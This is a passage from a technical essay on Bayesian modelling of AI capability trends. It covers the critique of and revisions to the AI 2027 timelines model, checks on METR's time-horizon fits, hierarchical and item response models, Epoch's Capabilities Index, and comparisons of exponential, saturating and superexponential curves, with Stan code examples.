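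The arithmetic shows why the peak did not move. Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so the two are 35.8 doublings apart. On the 10% curve, those doublings take 44 months, and going from 15 minutes to infinity takes one more month. If a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon, which was Lifland's threshold, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays its arrival by about eight months. With steady doublings, the delay would be more than 13 years.

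The nanosecond run is a sensitivity analysis, and its result was alarming because the answer changed too little. The answer changes too much, however, with the value of α. The curve reaches infinity after 90 months if α is 5% and after 30 months if it is 15%, yet the original forecast fixed α at exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

titotal also ran the curves backwards and compared them with the horizons that METR had measured for earlier AI models. With the forecast's median parameters and its research speedup included, the superexponential curve missed the past data badly. The "exponential" one came closer without fitting well. Running the research speedup backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the effect of AI tools at only 3–30%.

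### The reply and the revisions

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the nanosecond test by arguing that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time too, which shifts the whole curve to the right. On the shifted curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answer is sound for the curve, but the published code treated H₀ and T₀ as independent, even though the forecasters believed they were related. Gabry and colleagues warn that looking at one parameter at a time, with the others fixed, can't show what a joint prior implies.

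The infinite horizon is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about whether it is impossible data. titotal finds it unreasonable because a person with enough time could accomplish almost anything, and an AI would have to match that. AI Futures Project replies that the time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, as METR's own researchers had argued. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon's growth must at some point outpace any exponential. This argument supports an infinite horizon at some date, but it gives little reason to expect one 45 months after April 2025, a date that comes entirely from T₀ and α.

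The critic titotal was right about the past data, because of a bug in the code that neither side had suspected. The forecast let AI's effect on the speed of research grow from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, and the code interpolated the multiplier itself on a log scale, which made it √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. When run backwards, the faulty version drops below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down. Correcting the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the fixes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, plus a few small ones by the team, moved Lifland's median for this version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about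 55% to about 30%.

After the fix, the superexponential curve matched the past much better and the exponential curve matched it worse. The team called the good match largely luck, since nobody had run the check before publication, and said that running it would have exposed the bug. They don't want backcasts to constrain a forecast tightly, because the past horizons are few and noisy and the trend could change. That is reasonable, but a backcast can catch a coding error even if the trend isn't stable.

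Their replacement model starts its simulations in 2012, so they can compare each simulated past with the historical record. Lifland also did a small prior elicitation on himself. Without looking at what his answers implied for α, he estimated how much easier it is to get from one-week to four-week tasks than from one-hour to four-hour tasks, then made the same comparison between weeks and years. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last at short horizons and about 30% easier at long ones, so no single α fits both. He kept the simple formula with a median of 8%, partly because 30% matched the past poorly, and acknowledged that the curve is probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

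### Fake data from the posterior

Once a model has seen data, the standard can be stricter. A posterior predictive check simulates new data sets from the posterior and compares them with the real one. In Stan, it takes one more block at the end of the program from the first section:

```
generated quantities {
  vector[N] y_rep;
  for (n in 1:N)
    y_rep[n] = normal_rng(g * t[n], 0.5);
}
```

Each posterior draw of g now produces four simulated horizons, y_rep. Deleting the likelihood line from the model block turns the same code into a prior predictive check.

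To compare fake and real data, the modeller picks a test quantity T, some number computed from a data set, such as its average or its largest value. The tail probability is

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y),

the share of fake data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real one. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces this feature of the data. Which features to test depends on the purpose. Gelman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), look for checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the questions that matter most.

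For the toy model, T can be the average of the four measurements, in doublings above 60 minutes. The real average is 1.50. The fake averages centre on 1.07, and 7% of them are at least 1.50. All four real horizons lie above the line that the posterior mean predicts, as one would expect if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true starting horizon was longer than the 60 minutes that the model treats as exact.

A standard objection is that testing a model on the data it was fitted to counts the data twice, which can hide a poor match. In the toy model, fitting to the four horizons had already pulled the growth rate from 1.75 to 2.72, which closed much of the gap before the test began. When the parameter values come from the prior instead, only 0.9% of the fake averages reach 1.50. Gabry and colleagues recommend test quantities that no parameter controls directly. Their pollution models assume normally distributed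 errors, and a normal distribution has no parameter for skewness, so they tested skewness. A single regression line for the whole world failed completely, and a model that grouped countries by their measured pollution did best.

Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that many common plots can mislead because they rest on assumptions that the data may not meet. A smooth density curve, for example, suits continuous measurements but not METR's raw results, which are passes and failures. Comparing predicted and actual success rates among tasks of similar length works better for those.

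### Short tasks in METR's curve

METR made this comparison for its own S-shaped curve. It fits the curve by maximum likelihood, so there is no posterior, but the same reasoning applies. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real AI agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial.

Such failures have a surprisingly large effect on the fit. If an agent fails one attempt in ten on tasks where a steep curve predicts 99.9% success, a shallower curve that predicts 90% makes those ten results about 39 times as probable. A few careless errors therefore flatten the whole curve. The long tasks do little to prevent this, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

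To measure the effect, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the new results were strictly better, the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model with a large drop, probably because it was the closest to the edge of the task suite.

METR then tried other curves, including one that caps success at 99.5% and several with thicker tails. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting, and predicting the results on that family. The ordinary logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted best. Three of the other alternatives, including the one capped at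 99.5%, did about as well as the original. The original curve does fit short tasks poorly, but sharing the slope improved predictions more than changing the curve's shape did.

### A measurement the model hadn't seen

Checking predictions against data that played no part in the fit removes the double-use problem. Gabry and colleagues call this the ideal comparison, though it isn't always feasible. For the toy model, Claude Opus 4.6 provides such data, since the last measurement in the fit came from a model released ten weeks earlier. The posterior predicted about 6 hours (90% interval 3 to 12), while forward simulation from the prior alone predicted 3.2 hours (interval 1.3 to 7.5). The table gives the probability that each forecast assigned to a result at least as high as METR's corrected headline figure, and does the same for two variants of that figure.

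| Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | Prior only | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 h 59 min (METR's corrected figure) | 0.5% | 5% |
| about 9 h (failures under 15 minutes changed to successes) | 2% | 17% |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 6% | 33% |

Conditioning improved the forecast in every row. At the headline figure of 12 hours, the updated forecast had about 8.5 times the probability density of the forward simulation, but 12 hours is at the very top of the updated forecast's interval. The comparison also makes the toy model look slightly better than it should, because the model's inputs predate METR's correction. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the 5% in the first row would become about 3%. The real growth rate may be higher than 2.72 doublings a year, or METR's number for Opus 4.6 may be too high. The spread between the rows makes it hard to rule out an overestimate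 by METR.

One result also can't show whether the model is well calibrated. A forecaster would need dozens of such predictions to learn whether 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. They should write each one down before METR publishes, so that nobody can adjust the noise level afterwards to fit the result.

The test is also a weak check on the forecast for 2027 and 2028. The variant of the toy model that treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon as uncertain also predicts 6 hours for Opus 4.6, with almost the same interval, but its median date for a 167-hour horizon is five months later than the original model's. The shape of the curve is just as hard to test early, because a year after the start the AI 2027 curve and steady doubling differ by less than 0.3 doublings, well within the noise of a single METR measurement. After two years the gap is nearly two doublings, but the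 faster curve has by then reached 38 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

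## Hierarchical models and partial pooling of AI benchmark results

A single METR time horizon is noisy, partly because METR fits each AI model's curve separately. A hierarchical model estimates many related quantities together, treating them as draws from a common distribution whose centre and spread it learns from the same data. Benchmarks suit this approach because many AI models attempt the same tasks.

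### Pooling five slopes

In an invented example, separate fits of METR's success curve to five AI models give slopes (β) of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.15.

With no pooling, the analyst keeps the five estimates as they are. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that every AI model has the same true slope and uses the average, 0.7. Partial pooling lies between these extremes and assumes that the true slopes differ but come from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It pulls each estimate towards μ, an effect called shrinkage.

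The data determine how strong the pull is. The five estimates have a variance of 0.05. Measurement error alone would give a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, so the remaining 0.0275 is an estimate of τ², the variance of the true slopes. The partially pooled slope is

μ + (estimate − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error. The fraction here is 0.0275/0.05, so each slope keeps 55% of its distance from the average.

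| No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Partial pooling moves an AI model's slope further toward μ when the model has less data. If the last slope had a standard error of 0.3, and μ and τ stayed the same, it would keep 23% of its distance from μ and end at 0.77. If all five standard errors were 0.25, measurement error could explain the whole spread in the slopes. The estimate of τ would then be zero, and partial pooling would become complete pooling.

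In Stan, pooling takes one line, the first in the model block. The program below omits the data block and the priors for mu and tau.

```
parameters {
  real mu;              // average slope
  real<lower=0> tau;    // spread of the true slopes
  vector[5] beta;       // true slope of each AI model
}
model {
  beta ~ normal(mu, tau);
  estimate ~ normal(beta, 0.15);
}
```

Stan draws mu and tau from the posterior along with the slopes, so the results also reflect uncertainty about how much the AI models really differ. That uncertainty is large because there are only five models.

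### Item response models

Educational testing has a similar problem, since a student's percentage score depends on which questions happened to be on the exam. Testers have used the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, since the 1960s to separate the student from the questions. It gives the probability that student j answers question i correctly as

σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The two parameters in the name are b and a. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Fitting the model to a grid of right and wrong answers estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once. For AI benchmarks, AI models take the place of students and tasks the place of questions.

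### METR's two stages

Kwa and colleagues changed the 2PL by setting a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time people need for it, instead of estimating it from the AI results, and by giving a slope to each AI model instead of each task. Because there are far fewer AI models than tasks, this removes most of the parameters. It also gives each AI model's time horizon directly in minutes, and that horizon doesn't change when METR tests another AI model.

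The first stage fits the curve to each AI model's results, typically eight attempts per task. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate. Setting the curve's success probability to p and solving for the task length gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.8 this is h(1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If all five AI models in the example had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, slopes estimated separately would give 80% horizons from 1.9 to 15 minutes. Partial pooling would narrow this range to between 4.5 and 12 minutes, and complete pooling would give 8.3 minutes for all of them.

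In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizons against release date, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. METR gets the interval for the doubling time by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, and repeating the analysis 10,000 times. It calls this a hierarchical bootstrap, but the procedure pools no information between AI models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages loses information and that fitting everything together could use the data better.

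### A penalty that acted as a prior

The penalty term that METR corrected in March 2026 was proportional to β², and the code maximised the log-likelihood minus this term. This is the same as giving the slope β a normal prior centred on zero and reporting the MAP estimate, the most probable value under the posterior. METR had unintentionally adopted a poor prior, because a slope of zero would mean that an AI model does equally well on ten-second and ten-hour tasks.

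Flattening the curves raised the estimated 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. If an AI model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 7.2 hours with a slope of 0.7 and 10.1 hours with a slope of 0.6. The same change in slope lowers the 50% horizon from 8.3 minutes to 6.0 minutes for an AI model that succeeds on only 20% of one-hour tasks. The penalty therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak AI models to strong ones. METR fixed this by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker, which leaves it with no practical effect.

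METR then pulled each slope towards the average slope, a more sensible target. Predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where every AI model shares one slope. That limit is the shared-slope curve that did best in METR's comparison of curve shapes. METR concludes that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each AI model outweighs the benefit. In a hierarchical model, this would show up as a τ close to zero.

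The choice of slope greatly affects the headline figure for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's results imply a slope of about 0.6 for this model alone, while the shared slope is a little over 0.8. Using the shared slope lowers the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95 minutes. The held-out test supports the shared slope for the task lengths in METR's suite, but can't show whether it holds for longer tasks.

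### Moss's joint model

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two stages with a single Stan program that estimates task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. The program gives every task its own difficulty and discrimination, as the 2PL does, and still uses human time. In simplified form:

- The chance that AI model j succeeds on task i is σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)).
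- The difficulty bᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean c + k log tᵢ, where tᵢ is the human time, and a spread that the program estimates.
- The ability θⱼ follows a trend in release date.

The second line implements partial pooling. If the results provide little information about a task, its estimated difficulty stays close to the usual difficulty for tasks of its length, but clear results can move the estimate far from that value. The model therefore treats human time as evidence about difficulty rather than as its definition.

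Moss tried four shapes for the trend, which the next section compares. Under steady exponential growth, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's estimate. The joint fit carries uncertainty about each task and each AI model into the interval for the trend. But Moss treats the human times as exact, and he warns that this makes his intervals too narrow. The program has hundreds of linked parameters, which can make sampling difficult, as a later section explains.

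Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Moss reports that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. He also assumes that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, an assumption he considers decent but not certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and fits a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to linear elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predict held-out results better, so equal numbers of doublings probably don't represent equal progress.

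### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% horizon" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

Consider an AI model with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours. It has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, so its typical 80% horizon is one hour. Suppose that a third of one-hour tasks are as hard as an average 10-minute task, a third are average, and a third are as hard as an average 6-hour task. Its success rates on them are 96%, 80% and 40%, which average 72%. Its success rate is 40 points lower on the hard tasks than on the average ones but only 16 points higher on the easy ones, because it can't exceed 100%.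 Its average success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 33 minutes, which is its marginal 80% horizon. If the easy and hard tasks differed from the average by a factor of 22 instead of 6, its marginal 80% horizon would be 13 minutes. Its 50% horizon would still be four hours, because at that length the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard tasks lower it.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR reported about 15 minutes. The marginal figure matters more to someone who gives an AI model a task without knowing how hard it is. Moss's typical figure is 26 times his marginal one, a difference of 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at his growth rate. He writes in his summary that the choice between them changes forecasts by no more than about a year, but his dates for a one-month horizon under steady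 growth differ by 20 months.

### Barry's version

Moss first wrote that METR reports the typical horizon. A METR researcher replied that its method is closer to estimating the marginal horizon, because each curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, and mixing them flattens the curve. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed. Moss withdrew the claim, though he doubts that METR's figure matches either definition, since METR never explicitly averages over difficulty.

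If METR's figures are roughly marginal, Moss's marginal figures should be close to METR's, but Moss's are many times lower. Barry built his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model and also calculated marginal horizons. His 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

Barry's explanation is that Moss's model mixes measured and estimated human times. METR timed people who completed some of the tasks, but for others a researcher only estimated the time. Barry had heard that where METR had both, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Moss's model uses the same spread for all tasks, so it treats errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty. This widens the spread, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry modelled the two groups separately and defined the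 horizon only for tasks that people had completed.

His account also fits what the METR researcher expected. Errors in human times flatten METR's curves, so a method that corrected for them should give higher 80% horizons than METR's, and Barry's does. Moss's 0.8 minutes is therefore probably much too low. Barry's factor of two is less certain, because he had not yet published his model, he thought his choice of data raised his horizons somewhat, and he made the comparison before METR removed the penalty, which had been lowering its 80% horizons. Moss found the explanation plausible, but he thinks any estimate of the 80% horizon depends mostly on the prior, because the public data has only one human time per task.

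The trend is less sensitive to these errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) extended METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

In a March post, METR listed a fully Bayesian model among the options it had not yet explored thoroughly. In August, its results page still followed the original paper's method, with a larger set of tasks. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has separate appendices on estimating difficulty, diagnostics for time horizons and a modelling method labelled MCI.

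### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar model to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Capabilities Index. The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the 2PL with benchmarks as the questions. The data are 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The overlaps place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even though most benchmarks that challenge one are too hard or too easy for the other.

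Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes in proportion. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale the best AI models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizon, the horizon doubles roughly every four months at this rate. The published index uses a different scale, so one point on it is not one of these units.

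The method is Bayesian only in a limited sense. Ho and colleagues minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large parameter values. With normally distributed errors, this gives the MAP estimate under normal priors, much like METR's old penalty. They set the strength of the penalty to 0.1 by default, whereas partial pooling would learn it from the data. They also estimate a single value for each parameter instead of a posterior. Their error bars show how far a capability or difficulty can move before the fitting error rises by 5%. Like METR, they fit the trend in a separate second step. The trend seems robust to the choice of benchmarks, since dropping random subsets of them 100 times gave slopes between 0.43 and 0.64.

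A hierarchical version would help most with new benchmarks. Few AI models do well on them yet, so Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Partial pooling would pull those uncertain estimates towards the difficulties of other benchmarks. The method also uses average scores, so splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index. Results for individual questions would solve this, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Even with pooling, the method would still describe each AI model with one number, although Claude models score higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images.

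Ho and colleagues also used the index to look for accelerations. On simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When the simulated pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data it found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

METR's November study of Anthropic uses the same index, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling it found comes on top of the 2024 acceleration. A joint Bayesian model could treat the date and size of each break as unknowns and estimate the probability that the pace had changed, with a range for how much.

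## Comparing exponential, logistic and superexponential trends

A forecast of AI progress depends on whether growth is steady, speeding up or about to stall. Two curves with different shapes can fit every measurement so far and still give dates years apart for the same milestone.

### Five candidate curves

Let f(t) be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon t years after some starting date, so each increase of 1 in f is one doubling of the horizon. Most curves that forecasters fit are versions of these five.

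| Curve | f(t) | What the horizon does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Doubles every 1/b years (exponential growth) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doubles faster and faster if c is positive, but stays finite |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Accelerates if p > 1, slows if p < 1, matches the linear curve if p = 1 |
| Saturating | a + Lσ(k(t − m)) | Grows fastest at time m, then levels off |
| Finite-time singularity | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on the date t₀ |

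The doubling time at any moment is one divided by the slope of f. On a quadratic with b = 2 and c = 0.5, it falls from six months to three months over the first two years and keeps falling without reaching zero. On the singularity curve it is (t₀ − t)²/b, so each time the time left until t₀ halves, the doubling time falls to a quarter of its previous value. The AI 2027 curve also reaches infinity on a fixed date, but it rises more slowly than the singularity curve as it approaches that date.

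If f follows an S-curve, the horizon can still double many times after the inflection point, where f stops accelerating. If the horizon itself, measured in minutes, follows an S-curve, it can double only once more after the inflection point because it has already reached half its ceiling.

### Scoring a curve against data

The traditional Bayesian score for a model M is its marginal likelihood, the probability that it gives to the data when averaged over its prior:

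p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. In *Bayesian modeling using Stan*, Dablander compares power-law and exponential models of how reaction times fall with practice, and presents this as the prior predictive view of model comparison. This approach scores the predictions each model makes from its prior, so the choice of prior can decide the result.

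The worked example in the first section shows how badly a trend forecast can fail. Readers can add a term ct² to its straight line, with a normal prior centred on zero for c, and compare the two versions on the same four horizons.

| Standard deviation of the prior for c | Bayes factor, quadratic over linear | Posterior for c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 ± 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |

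The last two rows have almost the same posterior and so make almost the same forecasts. But the odds against the quadratic rise from 2:1 to 20:1, because the wider prior spreads its probability over implausible curvatures that the data rule out. Modellers rarely have a firm reason to choose a width of 1 over 10, so a Bayes factor for curvature mostly reflects a prior width chosen with little thought.

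ELPD-LOO avoids most of this by scoring each observation with a posterior fitted to all the others:

ELPD-LOO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ means the data without observation i. Higher is better. The data have already narrowed the prior by the time the model makes each prediction, so a vague prior costs little. But the score doesn't test extrapolation. To predict a horizon from mid-2025, the model can use horizons from both before and after that date, and any smooth curve can fill a gap between two known points.

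Leave-future-out validation tests how well a model forecasts. It fits the model to the data up to some date, scores its predictions for the following months, then moves the date forward and repeats. When the whole record contains perhaps 20 AI models, only a few such tests are possible, and the length of the record limits how far ahead they can test.

Stacking combines models instead of ranking them. It picks non-negative weights w that add up to one and maximise

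Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

Stacking weights define the mixture of models that best predicts left-out observations. They aren't probabilities that each model is true, and they have the same weakness as leave-one-out scoring. When two models make nearly the same predictions, a few observations can change the weights substantially.

### What Moss found

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four of the five curves with the joint item response model described in the previous section, changing only the trend. Their ELPD-LOO scores differ by at most about 6 points, and Moss reports a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.067 for all four. The linear curve doubles every 4.3 months. The dates come from the same fits.

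| Curve | One-month horizon, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
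| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates differ by 10 months at one month and by 31 months at 125 years. Each interval is conditional on its own curve being right, so none includes the disagreement between the rows.

The six-point gap could come from a few surprising results among the thousands in the total, even though it means that one curve gave the left-out results, taken together, about 400 times the probability that another gave them. Leave-one-out scoring is also an even weaker test here than usual, because Moss lets each AI model's ability deviate from the trend. When one task result is left out, the same AI model's results on the other tasks still give a good estimate of its ability, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. A stronger test would leave out every result from the newest AI models and predict those.

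Moss also fitted a model with a finite-time singularity, but the posterior for its date hardly moved from the prior, so any singularity date estimated from these data mostly reflects the prior. The power-law fit was more informative because its posterior left no support for an exponent below one. This is evidence against a gradual slowdown over the whole period, but not against a ceiling that growth has only just begun to approach, so the saturating curve can fit equally well.

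The priors in all these fits came from AI coding agents. Moss thought they looked reasonable and did no sensitivity analysis, expecting the large amount of data to make the priors unimportant. That is probably right for the average growth rate, but the toy example suggests that the assumption needs checking for curvature.

### One break or continuing acceleration

A METR researcher pointed out to Moss that the horizons go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data. The scores then differed by only about 3 points, but the data had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

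A data science student later fitted a line with one break and posted the result as a comment. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. The broken line got 64% of the stacking weight against a straight line, which the student described as only a lean toward the broken line because the two fit almost equally well. Nobody has reviewed this fit, but the break date roughly matches the April 2024 break in Epoch's index, which uses mostly different data.

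A broken line and a quadratic can fit the same past data but give different forecasts, because the acceleration is a single past change in the broken line and continues in the quadratic.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this using essentially leave-future-out validation. It compares eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures: Epoch's index, METR's horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch's researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one observation and repeated. Across the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.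 On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

This is the best evidence on the trend's shape so far, because it scores predictions of data that the fit had not used. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI can't determine the growth rate. The winning curve, which has a separate line for reasoning models, was also included with hindsight. The test on METR's horizons starts in January 2024, and a forecaster then couldn't have proposed that line because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model until September.

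The speed-up may also be specific to what companies train for. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for AI models that answer without written-out reasoning, finds an exponential curve more natural than a linear or hyperbolic one. Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from the scale, because horizons would rise quickly through the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

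### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that growth may be about to end. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. They also built a model in Stan that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the boost from reasoning. The base curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. In this model, capability then levels off unless another breakthrough arrives.

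A product of S-curves, each rising as the last one flattens, looks roughly exponential for as long as new ones keep coming. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this. Their theory explains the past trend, but whether the trend continues depends on new inventions, and nobody can predict when those will arrive.

The statistical evidence is much weaker. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon and the comparison uses the horizon itself. On that scale, a miss by a factor of two adds about 1,000 times as much squared error at 160 minutes as at 5 minutes, so the result depends mostly on the last few AI models. The two-part model with exponential parts has an error of 2,875, although it includes a simple exponential as a special case and so couldn't do worse than one if both fits had minimised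 the same error. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair and say they tested nothing out of sample.

Later measurements count against the single S-curve, whose ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a 137-minute horizon on the version of METR's suite used in the analysis, so the ceiling is around four and a half hours at most. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on that version, though with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Claude Opus 4.6 was later well above the ceiling on the newer suite, even when METR counted only private tasks. The two-part model is harder to reject because its projection matches METR's until about July 2026, then falls below it. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is evidence against the two-part model, but it covers only one company.

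### A horizon measured against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon differently, as the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fitted a success curve to them too. If the AI model's curve has 50% horizon h and slope β, and the human curve has hₚ and βₚ, the two cross at the task length t* given by

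log t* = (β log h − βₚ log hₚ)/(β − βₚ).

When the slopes become equal, the denominator is zero and t* is infinite. The post's author argues that AI slopes have been flattening toward the human slope, so this horizon should grow hyperbolically and reach infinity on a definite date. The argument doesn't apply to METR's 50% horizon, which becomes infinite only if AI success stops falling with task length.

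Akaike weights compare the curves by how well each fits, after a penalty for extra parameters. On the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola has a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. On METR's own horizon, the hyperbola has 0.45 and the exponential 0.55. Models were projected to overtake the human testers at every task length in September 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly did so early, with a horizon of 444 billion minutes.

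That figure shows how sensitive the measure is to small changes in slope. The human slope is 0.38 and Claude Opus 4.5's is 0.40. With these rounded values the formula gives about 4 billion hours, but with an AI slope of 0.45 it would give about 1,700 hours. The measure is just as sensitive to the human baseline. METR's testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and their curve implies they would succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded on 50%, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes.

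The case for a hyperbola depends on AI slopes really changing. If all AI models share one slope, the denominator is constant, and the human-relative horizon grows exponentially whenever METR's does. METR's tests on held-out tasks, described in the previous section, favoured a shared slope. The slope trend is also noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even among OpenAI's models alone, and the slopes date from before METR corrected the penalty that had flattened its curves. The formula does explain why an infinite horizon needn't mean unlimited ability, since it only requires AI to beat a particular group of people at every task length.

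### What the shape does to the date

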